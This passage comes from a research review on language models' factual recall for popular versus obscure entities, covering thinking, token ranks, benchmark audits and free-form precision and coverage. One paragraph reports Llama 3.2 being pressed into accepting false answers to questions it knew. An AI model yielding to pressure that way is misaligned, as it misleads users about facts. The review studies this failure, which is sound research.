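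Gekhman and colleagues found no evidence that thinking helps most with the complicated questions in SimpleQA Verified, as it should if it helped mainly by breaking questions into steps. However, only about a tenth of the questions require several steps. The researchers then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to test two other explanations for why thinking helps.

The first explanation is that generating more text gives the model more computation before it answers. To test this, the team replaced the model's thinking with the phrase "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Using the phrase only once helped less, so switching the model to its thinking mode can't explain the whole gain. On SimpleQA Verified, performance improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and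 then declined. Filler of any length did worse than real thinking.

The rest of the benefit seems to come from related facts that the model mentions while thinking. The team extracted these facts, removed any that gave the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking turned off. This reproduced most of the improvement in pass@k. The list works rather like the preceding text in WikiProfile, except that the model wrote it. In both cases, though, related facts could help a model guess better as well as recall an answer.

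The model's final answer was more likely to be wrong when its thinking contained invented related facts. Favouring attempts whose intermediate facts were all correct improved accuracy.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. It concludes that models trained to reason don't by default reason in the way that works best for recalling facts, but that further training with rewards for correct answers can teach them to.

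### Thinking and the most obscure facts

In WikiProfile, thinking added 20.1 points for Gemini 3 Pro in the tail and 11.3 points in the head, which narrowed the gap. But the tail had more room for improvement, and thinking recovered a smaller share of the encoded facts that the model could not recall without it. It recovered 55% of these facts in the tail and about 73% in the head.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports a weaker effect from thinking. Across 30 pairs of models with and without thinking, thinking raised the overall score in 18, and the average gain was 2.3 points. The benchmark sorts questions into seven tiers of obscurity, based on which of six reference models could answer them. Thinking helped most in tiers 3 and 4, and not at all in tier 7, the most obscure. Li concludes that thinking helps models retrieve knowledge but can't create knowledge they haven't stored.

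Some of this disagreement comes from how the two benchmarks treat refusals. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* counts a refusal as a failure to answer, and thinking made some models more cautious. For example, thinking lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 11 points. WikiProfile leaves refusals out of a question's grade.

The larger difference is in how obscure the facts in each benchmark are. All the rare facts in WikiProfile come from the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article, which has at least 50 words. Half of the questions in tier 7 are about little-cited computer scientists. Even the best models answer only about a quarter of that tier correctly, whereas Gemini 3 Pro passed all four plain questions for about 60% of the tail facts in WikiProfile. WikiProfile's tail is probably closer in difficulty to the middle tiers, where thinking helped in both studies.

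The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Thinking can recover facts that a model has stored but can't readily state, and these facts are probably common in the middle tiers and rare in tier 7. The tier at which they become rare depends on the model. In tier 6, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 16.5% of the questions correctly without thinking and 46.4% with it, so a score without thinking can greatly understate what a model can produce, even on very obscure facts.

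### How highly models rank the answers they don't give

Another way to look for unstated knowledge is to examine the probabilities a model assigns to every token in its vocabulary before producing each token. If the first token of the correct answer ranks just below the one the model produced, the model may have come close to answering correctly.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured these ranks for errors that two small models made with high confidence, meaning an average probability of at least 95% per token.

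| Model | Questions | Median rank of correct answer | Correct answer in top 5 | Correct answer in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | PopQA | 42 | 21% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 6 | 46% | 92% |
| Qwen-8B | PopQA | 16 | 28% | 81% |
| Qwen-8B | TriviaQA | 5 | 56% | 94% |

Huang and colleagues treat PopQA as the long tail and TriviaQA as the head, and conclude that models have gaps in their knowledge of obscure entities but retain facts about common ones even when they answer wrongly. However, PopQA also includes many popular subjects, and TriviaQA's quiz questions often contain clues that PopQA's short templates lack. The difference in ranks between the two datasets could therefore come from the wording or the kinds of answer as well as from popularity. Comparing popular and obscure subjects within PopQA would be a better test.

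The ranks are also hard to interpret on their own. A correct token at rank 42 is still far above most of the 32,768 tokens Mistral-7B can choose from. But a token such as a common first name could rank highly for almost any question about a person, so a high rank is weak evidence that the model has stored the particular fact.

In another test in the same paper, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations distinguished correct answers from confident errors moderately well. This suggests that the activations carry some information about whether an answer is right, but not that they contain the correct answer when the model gives a wrong one. The paper's results need confirmation because it gives conflicting accuracy figures for the same models. In one table Mistral-7B becomes less accurate after training to follow instructions, and in another it becomes more accurate.

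*Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a model can answer a question wrongly even when it has stored the fact. The researchers selected questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings, then pressed it to accept a false answer. In 46 cases where Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters accepted the false answer, they asked the question again. The model answered correctly in 16 cases when the whole conversation was still present, and in 42 when the earlier conversation contained only the original question and a neutral reply. Its parameters were the same each time, so the difference came from the context. The equivalent differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

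### Is the limit capacity or recall?

Calderon and colleagues emphasise recall, while *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* treats accuracy on obscure facts mainly as a measure of how much a model can store. Storage is clearly a problem for small models even on WikiProfile, where the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model failed to encode 85% of the facts. For the largest models, failures of recall account for most errors on WikiProfile, but no comparable test exists for facts as obscure as those in tier 7.

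Size also seems to improve recall. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of encoded facts that models could recall without thinking rose from 6% at 1 billion parameters to 24% at 4 billion, 37% at 12 billion and 47% at 27 billion. The counting rule may exaggerate this rise, but the results don't support the idea that size helps only with storage. Calderon's team conclude that larger models store more but don't necessarily access it better, because recall failures rose from 13% to 32% of all facts between the smallest and largest models. But the larger models had also encoded many more facts that they could fail to recall.

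If better training could easily fix recall, newer models should answer more factual questions correctly than older ones of the same size. Li found little or no improvement among open models released between 2023 and 2026. Either developers have not yet found training methods that improve recall much, or the smaller models did not store most of the facts in the benchmark Li used.

A model may store some facts more strongly than others. A model that has read a fact only a few times may have learned it just well enough to reproduce it after 100 words of the original article, but not in reply to a short question. This would count as a recall failure in WikiProfile, yet more training text about the fact might fix it. Weak storage would also explain why models recall rare facts less well, even among facts they have encoded. Calderon and colleagues suggest adding questions and answers to the training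 text, as well as changing later training.

Experiments with invented facts could separate the two explanations. Researchers would vary how often each fact appears in training, then test whether the model can reproduce it with and without the original text. If accuracy on plain questions, asked without that text, catches up as the number of appearances grows, then many recall failures in the tail come from too little exposure. If it stays behind however often the fact appears, more text of the same kind won't help, and the remedy has to be a change in how models learn to use what they have stored.

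## Checks on the questions themselves

Models score lower on tail entities in almost every tiered test, but the tiers may differ in more than popularity. Obscure entities could have more ambiguous names, and questions about them could be harder or have more mistakes in their reference answers. Other questions are too easy because a model can guess the answer without knowing the fact.

### Guessable answers

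*When Not to Trust Language Models* found that names often give away the answers to PopQA's country questions, even for obscure subjects. When a relation has few possible answers, models tend to give the most common one. Sun and colleagues list a GPT-4 error that looks like such a guess. When asked for the profession of Tj Singh, known for the film *John Carter*, GPT-4 replied "Actor", but the reference answer was "Visual effects". The same guess would have counted as correct for an equally obscure actor.

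Guessing makes the drop between tiers look smaller than it is. Let K be the share of facts that a model knows in a tier, and b the chance that it correctly guesses one it doesn't know. If the model answers every question, its accuracy is

A = K + (1 − K)·b.

Suppose a model knows 60% of the facts about head entities and 20% of those about tail entities. If the questions ask for authors, which are almost impossible to guess, it scores 60% and 20%. If they ask for countries, and it correctly guesses 70% of those it doesn't know, it scores 88% and 76%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 12, although the model knows just as much about countries as about authors.

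Rearranging the formula removes the effect of guessing:

K = (A − b) / (1 − b).

The simplest estimate of b is the score of a program that always gives the most common answer. If 25% of the country questions have the answer "United States", the corrected scores are (0.88 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 84% in the head and 68% in the tail. The gap is 16 points, still far below the true 40, because guessing from a place's name is right much more often than always giving the most common answer. A better baseline would guess from the name alone, for example with a simple classifier trained on the names of other places. If that baseline scored 70%, the correction would recover the true figures.

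Each tier needs its own baseline for guessing. Suppose the most common profession is the right answer to 10% of head questions and 30% of tail questions. If a model scores 50% on head questions and 44% on tail questions, correcting for these baselines gives 44% and 20%, so the gap between famous and obscure people grows from 6 points to about 24. The correction lowers the score too much if a model declines questions instead of guessing, so it suits tests that ask for a best guess.

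Guessing can't explain why accuracy falls in the tail, since it mostly hides the fall.

### Ambiguous names and wrong reference answers

An obscure entity may share its name with something better known. PopQA includes the question "What genre is Unknown?", which is about a fantasy magazine, but davinci-003 answered as if it were about music. For another question, about Michael Shelley's occupation, the reference answer is "singer-songwriter", so a reply about the applied mathematician of the same name counts as wrong.

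The most detailed audit is in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. Li checked the Wikidata questions in the three hardest of the benchmark's seven tiers against other sources. About 12% had an ambiguous name. For example, "Putnam" in "In what year was Putnam founded?" could be a place in Connecticut or a county in Florida. Some reference answers were wrong. Wikidata dated Makran Medical College to 2015 instead of 2017, and credited Giacometti's sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I* to the foundry that cast it.

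Before the audit, all the Wikidata questions in tiers 6 and 7 asked for founding years. Li looked for other kinds of fact, but between 33% and 46% of the obscure candidates failed a check against the web. Some kinds of fact were much more reliable than others, although these rates come from only about 120 checks in total.

| Fact recorded in Wikidata | Passed the web check | Common fault |
|---|---|---|
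| Where a river ends | 100% | None found |
| Founding year | About 95% | Wrong year |
| Founder | 75% | An organisation instead of a person |
| Sculptor | About 70% | The foundry instead of the artist |
| Screenwriter | 50% | The author of the story instead of the script |
| Headquarters | 25% | Out of date |

Li rewrote 64 questions to add a detail such as the country, replaced 51 and corrected four answers. A later automatic check flagged 89 of the 1,400 final questions, or 6.4%. Of these, 59 were about researchers with a prominent namesake, 29 were about other entities with shared names, and one had a wrong answer. Removing the flagged questions only slightly improved the fit between score and model size, from an R² of 0.900 to 0.910, and changed the size estimates for leading closed models by less than 5%.

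The automatic check looked for shared names, so it would have missed most wrong answers. A stable overall result is also weak evidence about tier 7, where faulty questions tend to collect. A question goes into that tier when all six reference models miss it, which is likely if the reference answer is wrong. When Li corrected such answers, the questions moved from tier 7 to tier 5, because some models had answered them correctly. Li also found 16 names in tier 7 that didn't belong to any computer scientist, and replaced them.

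Adding a detail such as a country or year made about 30% of the tier 7 candidates easy enough for tier 5. Some models probably knew these facts but could not tell which entity the question meant. But the added detail is also a clue, so ambiguity may not explain the whole change.

The web check covered only the hard tiers, so it doesn't show that reference answers are less reliable for obscure entities than for popular ones. Testing that would require the same check on a sample of head questions.

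### How much a faulty answer key can explain

If a share e of a tier's questions have wrong reference answers, and the model never happens to give the same wrong answer, its measured accuracy is

A = (1 − e)·K.

If a fraction e of the questions is faulty, even a model that knows every fact can score at most 1 − e. With 12% faulty, the maximum is 88%. If Li had used the unchecked candidate questions, 33% to 46% of which were faulty, the maximum would have been between 54% and 67%.

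Faulty questions lower a model's score more when it knows more. At an error rate of 15%, a model that knows 20% of the facts loses three points, while one that knows 90% loses 13.5. Wrong reference answers therefore can't explain the older results. In *Head-to-Tail*, GPT-4 answered 19.0% of tail questions correctly and 15.9% wrongly. Even if every answer marked wrong was actually right, it would have scored 34.9%, still below its 40.3% on head questions. Ambiguous questions might have made it decline to answer more often, but the benchmark's added details, such as publication years, should have limited this.

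Errors in the answer key matter more for current models. Suppose a model knows 90% of the facts in each tier, but 2% of the reference answers in the head and 15% of those in the tail are wrong. The model would score 88% on the head and 76% on the tail, a gap of about 12 points caused entirely by the answer key.

A high score on a tier limits how many of the tier's reference answers can be wrong. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% on tier 6 of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, so at most about a third of that tier's reference answers can be wrong, unless the model shares some of the errors. The best models score only 22% to 28% on tier 7, so a much larger share of its reference answers could be wrong.

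### Facts on which sources disagree

Some questions have no single answer to check against. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 closed-book questions that each have two documented answers. For example, one source gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910, and another gives 27 August.

Pan's team started from web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data. They used a language model to find pages that disagreed about the same fact and generated 8,254 candidate questions. They kept a question only if independent sources supported both answers and human reviewers approved it. A model's reply is complete if it gives both answers, partial if it gives one, and failed if it gives neither or includes an incorrect answer.

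| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

Kimi K3 had the highest complete rate of the 32 models. The strongest models nearly always gave at least one documented answer, but gave both only about half the time. For 206 questions, no model gave both answers.

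A model that gives a partial reply may still have stored the other answer. Thinking, which doesn't change a model's parameters, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's complete rate by 14 points. Exposure probably matters too, since models gave both answers more often when more pages supported the less common one. But Pan and colleagues counted those pages in a public web collection, which may differ from the models' training data.

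Pan's team treat a partial reply as a failure to recall all the documented answers. They also acknowledge that a documented answer may be a source's mistake. In that case, a model that gives only the better-supported date may be more useful than one that also gives the mistaken date, but it scores lower.

A test that accepts only one answer would mark some of these replies wrong. Kimi K3 gave exactly one answer to 45.3% of the questions. If the test chose its reference at random from the two documented answers, it would mark about half of those replies wrong, or about 23% of all the questions. If a tenth of the questions in a tail were disputed, this would lower Kimi K3's score on that tail by about 2.3 points. ElephantBench contains only disputed questions, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are. PopQA reduces the problem by accepting every answer that Wikidata lists, but this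 only works when Wikidata lists both.

### Are obscure questions harder in themselves?

If questions about rare facts were harder for reasons unrelated to a model's training data, people might find them harder too. Kandpal and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions items that five people had answered, comparing each person's answer with those of the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, whereas models do worst on them.

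The comparison is imperfect because the people could see the relevant Wikipedia text, while the models had to answer from memory. Kandpal's team suggest that people did better on rare subjects partly because those articles were shorter. A short article makes a village's founding year easier to find, but not easier to remember. The score also measured agreement with other readers, who could all have made the same mistake. The result is good evidence that the rare questions weren't confusingly worded, but weak evidence about how hard the facts are to recall. The team's retraining experiment is a better check because it kept the questions the same.

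*CoLoTa* (Toroghi, Guo and Sanner, 2025) takes existing questions and replaces their popular entities with obscure ones, while keeping the reasoning the same. For example, a question about whether Barack Obama and François Mitterrand could have met while both were presidents became one about whether Liau Hiok-hian and Virginia Raggi could have met while both were council members. To find each replacement, the team searched Wikidata for entities with similar properties and picked one with far fewer recorded facts.

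The dataset has 3,300 items. Half are yes-or-no questions adapted from the StrategyQA benchmark, and half are true-or-false claims adapted from the CREAK benchmark. The table shows accuracy when the models reasoned step by step without being shown examples.

| Model | Questions, original | Questions, obscure | Claims, original | Claims, obscure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 88% | 67% | 93% | 71% |
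| GPT-4o | 83% | 64% | 92% | 72% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73% | 52% | 92% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 52% | 93% | 58% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 65% | 50% | 84% | 42% |

Guessing has a large effect when there are only two possible answers. If the right answers are evenly split, b is 0.5, and correcting for guesses puts o1 at 76% on the original questions and 34% on the obscure ones, which doubles the drop from 21 points to 42. Refusals contribute little to o1's drop, because it still answered 97% of the obscure questions. They matter more for Llama 3.3, which answered 97% of the original claims but only 71% of the obscure ones. Its accuracy on the claims it answered fell from 87% to 59%, a smaller drop than the table suggests.

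Toroghi and colleagues also checked o1's reasoning by hand. Wikidata supported 95% of the facts o1 stated when answering questions about familiar entities, but only 69% when the entities were unfamiliar. The share of replies with valid logic fell from 100% to 83%. Missing facts were therefore probably the main problem, but o1 also reasoned less reliably about unfamiliar entities.

The drop in accuracy overstates the effect of popularity, because the team didn't only swap the entities but also reworded many items and made some harder. One original question was whether someone in Tokyo could take a taxi to the Metropolitan Museum of Art. In the new version, the person is in Victor Povzner's home town and the destination is the Jamjuree Art Gallery, so a model must first work out where Povzner comes from. Some of the original claims, such as "All nuns act in holy ways", weren't about a particular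 entity. The originals had also been public for years, so the answers may have been in the models' training data. Template questions make a cleaner comparison, because only the entity changes.

### Questions that people would ask

A tiered test can also be hard because its questions cover facts that few people want to know. The table compares the accuracy that Sun and colleagues found on all relations with the accuracy on relations that people were more likely to ask about.

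| Model | Films, all | Films, likelier | Books, all | Books, likelier | Academic, all | Academic, likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 41.7% | 43.8% | 21.3% | 39.1% | 10.0% | 11.2% |
| ChatGPT | 34.7% | 37.8% | 16.9% | 31.0% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 2 | 27.9% | 30.4% | 10.3% | 19.7% | 9.8% | 4.5% |

Accuracy on books nearly doubled, but accuracy on academic subjects fell for two of the three models. Unusual questions therefore don't explain why models do badly on academic subjects.

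Judging by the book scores, the filter seems to have removed two of the four templates, which have similar numbers of questions. If so, GPT-4 got only about 3.5% of the removed questions right, and Llama 2 got about 99% of them wrong. Questions that a model can almost never answer make the tiers look more alike, as guessable ones do. If Llama 2 was right on about 1% of the removed questions in every tier, its accuracy on the remaining book questions fell from about 29% in the head to 5% in the tail, a drop of about 24 points compared with the published 12.

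### Languages and regions

Most of these tests depend on English sources. *Head-to-Tail* takes its general questions from the English edition of DBpedia, and its questions and PopQA's are all in English. Suppose a novelist's page has 50,000 readers a month on the Indonesian Wikipedia and 300 on the English one. The novelist would be in the tail by English page views, although a model trained on Indonesian text might answer questions about the books accurately. An author with no English article might not appear in the test.

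Counts of training documents can have the same gap. BLOOM was trained on text in many languages, but Kandpal and colleagues counted relevant documents only in the English part. A fact with few relevant documents by their count may have had many more in another language.

There is some evidence that attention in English matters more than attention worldwide, at least for questions asked in English. For 78 questions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, English page views correlated at 0.77 with how many models knew the answer. The number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on the entity added nothing to the prediction after Li controlled for page views.

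Li also found that models recognised 22.6% of computer scientists with common East Asian surnames, mostly people with short Chinese names or a single initial for a given name, compared with 44.6% of those with distinctive names. Citation counts did not explain the gap. Some questions may have been ambiguous, or the models may have mixed up text about different people with the same name. Some of the citation counts were also wrong. Two researchers were credited with about 45,000 citations each because they had been given the citations of namesakes in other fields, and very few models recognised them. Such errors can put little-known people in the head and make models look worse on famous ones.

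*From Facts to Folklore* found that accuracy generally rose with popularity for Bengali cultural terms, so the pattern isn't limited to English. To separate the effects of language and popularity, researchers could ask about the same entities in several languages and measure their page views in each. If accuracy followed page views in the language of the question, an entity would need a separate tier for each language.

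## Free-form answers about popular and obscure entities

A fixed question tests only the fact its designer picked. Researchers can instead ask a model to write what it knows about an entity, split the text into single claims and check each one. The score then depends partly on which facts the model mentions, so the gap between popular and obscure entities can be very different from the gap in fixed-question tests.

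### Precision and coverage

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three systems for short biographies. Annotators broke each biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and compared them with English Wikipedia. The average biography had between 26 and 41 atomic facts, depending on the system. Whole sentences would have been too coarse to check, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

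Two ratios describe the result:

precision = supported claims / all claims in the text

coverage = reference facts that the text mentions / all reference facts

If a model writes ten claims about a village church and the sources support eight of them, its precision is 80%. If a reference list has 40 facts about the church and the model's text mentions six, its coverage is 15%. A model that wrote only two claims, both correct and on the list, would have a precision of 100% and a coverage of 5%.

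FActScore measures only precision, and only for the biographies that a model actually writes. Min's team illustrate the first limitation with a biography of Mary I of England that makes accurate claims but leaves out how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. The score also gives every claim equal weight, which *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, lists among the method's basic assumptions.

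### Biographies of famous and little-known people

Min's team chose 183 people with Wikipedia articles and sorted them into five levels of frequency by page views or mentions in Wikipedia, whichever was higher. "Very rare" people had a count below 100, and "very frequent" people had at least 100,000. ChatGPT's precision was 58% overall, but it fell from 80% to 16% as the people became rarer.

Wikipedia has less information about obscure people, so some true claims about them will be missing from it. To see how often this happened, the team searched the wider web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about rare and very rare people. Three were true, including one about a memoir by Hibo Wardere. If a tenth of the unsupported claims were true, the 16% accuracy would rise to about 24%, so gaps in Wikipedia explain little of the fall in accuracy.

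Searching the web didn't prevent the fall either. The precision of Perplexity's search-based system dropped by half between the most and least frequent people.

In all three systems, precision was also lower for claims that came later in a biography. Min and colleagues suggest that biographies begin with facts that are common in training text, such as nationality and profession, and that early mistakes lead to further ones.

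Llama 3.1 70B, a newer model, shows a similar weakness. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) reused the frequency levels while testing a way to stop Llama from copying copyrighted books. The method keeps Llama's output close to that of a small model trained only on openly licensed text. As the researchers loosened this limit, precision levelled off, but at a substantially lower level for rare and very rare people. They attribute this to Llama's unreliability on the long tail. They checked claims against web search results, so short Wikipedia articles probably don't explain the gap.

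*Sample, Align, Synthesize* (2025) combines several biographies of the same person and keeps only the content that appears in a minimum share of them. Precision was high for very famous people whether the minimum was 10% or 70%, but a high minimum worked better for very obscure people. Claims that change from one biography to the next therefore seem more likely to be invented when the person is obscure. Biographies of a famous person may differ because each mentions different true facts.

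### Entities without Wikipedia pages

For *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) took about 7,900 entities from real chatbot conversations and found that 52% had no Wikipedia page. They asked 15 models for a paragraph about each entity and checked the claims against up to ten web pages.

Zhao's team compared eight of the models on entities with and without Wikipedia pages. All eight, including two that could search the web, did worse on entities without pages. The models without search also did worse on rarer entities. The team estimated rarity from how improbable the entity's name was under Llama 3 8B, which is a crude measure because a famous entity can have an unusual name.

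These comparisons use a strict score, which gives a model one point if all its claims about an entity are correct and zero if any are wrong or it declines to answer. This score exaggerates differences in precision. If a paragraph has 27 independent claims, each with a 97% chance of being right, all of them will be right 44% of the time (0.97^27). If each claim has a 94% chance, all of them will be right only 19% of the time, so a small fall in precision can more than halve the strict score.

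The plain precision score has the opposite problem, because trivial claims inflate it. For example, a paragraph about the University of Cambridge earned credit for saying that Cambridge is a university. Declining to answer can also raise precision. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 93.4%, but wrote about only 73% of the entities. On the entities that all top five models wrote about, GPT-4o scored 95.1% and Haiku scored 93.7%.

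Zhao's team reviewed by hand the claims from three models that the automatic checker had marked as unsupported. The checker was wrong about 19% to 27% of them, often because it had failed to find the relevant passage. This could happen more often with obscure entities, which may have fewer pages repeating the same fact. The team also removed entities for which they found no usable web pages, so the most obscure ones are missing even from this test.

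### Precision and coverage in three popularity groups

Giordano and Razniewski measure coverage as well as precision. They prompt a model to list all the facts it knows about an entity as triples, or to return an empty list if it doesn't know the entity. They check the answers against the entity's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents.

To measure precision, a search program finds the ten passages most relevant to each claim. A judge model then labels the claim as supported by the passages, contradicted by them or neither, and only supported claims count. To measure coverage, a language model extracts reference facts from the documents, and the judge model checks whether the tested model's list of claims implies each fact.

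The comparison across popularity levels used 200 entities from each of three groups: entities with 10 to 19, 20 to 49, or at least 50 Wikidata statements. For each model and group, Llama 4 Scout judged 500 claims and 500 reference facts.

| Model | Measure | Low popularity | Middle | High popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 69.0% | 64.2% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Coverage | 34.0% | 34.0% | 47.2% |
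| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 37.4% | 42.8% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Coverage | 35.4% | 36.8% | 47.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 46.4% | 43.0% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Coverage | 9.2% | 9.2% | 8.6% |

GPT-5.4 mentioned more of the reference facts about popular entities than about obscure ones, but a smaller share of its claims about popular entities had support. DeepSeek V3.2 did better on popular entities by both measures. Llama 4 Scout's scores barely changed, perhaps because it writes so little: it gave only about six claims per entity in the main experiment.

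With 500 claims per group, the margin of error on GPT-5.4's 6.8-point fall in precision is about six points, so the fall is only slightly larger than chance could produce. The 13-point rise in coverage is much less likely to be due to chance.

### Why precision might fall for popular entities

The prompt is a likely cause, since it suggests 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and as few as 5 or 10 for less popular ones. To fill a longer list, a model has to include claims in which it has less confidence. When Giordano and Razniewski raised the suggested numbers from their lowest setting to their highest, GPT-5.4's precision fell from 66% to 55% and its coverage rose from 21% to 27%. The prompt may also explain some of the rise in coverage with popularity, since ten claims can't cover most of a long list of reference facts.

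The reference documents may also be less complete for popular entities. In a check of 100 random entities, 20 documents contained on average 41% of the information in 200 documents. More has been written about a famous subject, so more true claims about it probably fall outside its 20 documents. The judge must also leave a claim open when the passages conflict, which may happen more often with famous subjects. In the main experiment, which used a different judge, 28% of GPT-5.4's claims were left open and 5% were contradicted. Most of the claims that lowered its precision were therefore unconfirmed, and some of those may have been true.

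GPT-5.4 may also return empty lists for the obscure entities it has the least information about. This would raise its precision, because an empty list adds no wrong claims. When Giordano and Razniewski asked about 100 invented entities, GPT-5.4 generated claims for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. If DeepSeek also generates claims more often than GPT-5.4 for real entities it lacks information about, this would lower its precision mainly in the least popular group, which fits its results.

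Researchers could better distinguish these explanations if they asked for the same number of facts about every entity and reported unconfirmed and contradicted claims separately for each group.

### What a model leaves out

Free-form answers show which claims a model makes when it isn't asked for specific facts, including mistakes that a question writer might not think to test for. When asked about the Donald L. Conner House, GPT-5.4 gave the wrong architect and location. Claude Opus 4.6 made only five claims and didn't mention the architect, so its answer doesn't show whether it could have named the architect correctly.

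Coverage can change a great deal while a model's parameters stay the same. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 17% of the reference facts at low reasoning effort and 31% at high effort. It returned empty lists for 90 of 500 entities at low effort and 15 at high effort. Restricting GPT-5.4 to a fixed list of relations cut its coverage from 25% to 12%. GPT-5.4 also returned empty lists for 32 of 100 people and at most 16 of 100 entities in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that this reflects deliberate caution about people. If a model withholds facts about private individuals more often than about public figures, its coverage will fall in the tail even when its parameters encode the facts.

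*KGHaluBench* makes omissions easier to interpret by naming three facts that a 200-word overview must include and counting any missing fact as an error. The benchmark first checks whether the overview resembles a reference description of the entity, to separate models that don't recognise the entity from those that get its details wrong. Among models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, 55% of attempted overviews failed this check, compared with 12% for the larger proprietary models. Among overviews that passed, the error rate on the three facts fell less, from about 52% for the smaller models to 27% for the larger ones. Larger models are therefore much better at recognising an entity, but still miss many details.

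*KGHaluBench* estimates how hard each set of questions is, partly from the popularity of the entities, and scales accuracy up for harder sets. This makes random sets of questions more comparable, but the paper doesn't report results by tier, and a single adjusted score can't show how much worse a model does on obscure entities.

A more direct test of omissions would turn each reference fact that a model left out into a closed-book question. If the model answered many of these questions correctly, its low coverage would be partly due to leaving out facts it could recall. Running the test in each tier would show whether this happens more often with obscure entities.

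### How the pattern compares with fixed questions

Coverage is similar to accuracy on fixed questions, because leaving out a known fact lowers coverage just as declining a question lowers accuracy. Precision is more like accuracy when answering, because both exclude what the model didn't attempt. In *Head-to-Tail*, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more from head to tail entities than its accuracy when answering did. Similarly, GPT-5.4's free-form answers had lower coverage for unpopular entities, but their precision did not fall much.

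ChatGPT's precision fell much more steeply, from 80% to 16%. A model that has little information about a person can make only one mistake when answering a short question, but it can make dozens when writing a full biography. Precision can still fall considerably in newer models, as it did for GPT-5 in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*. The size of the fall depends on how much a model writes about entities it has little information about, so Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims and the share of refusals alongside precision.
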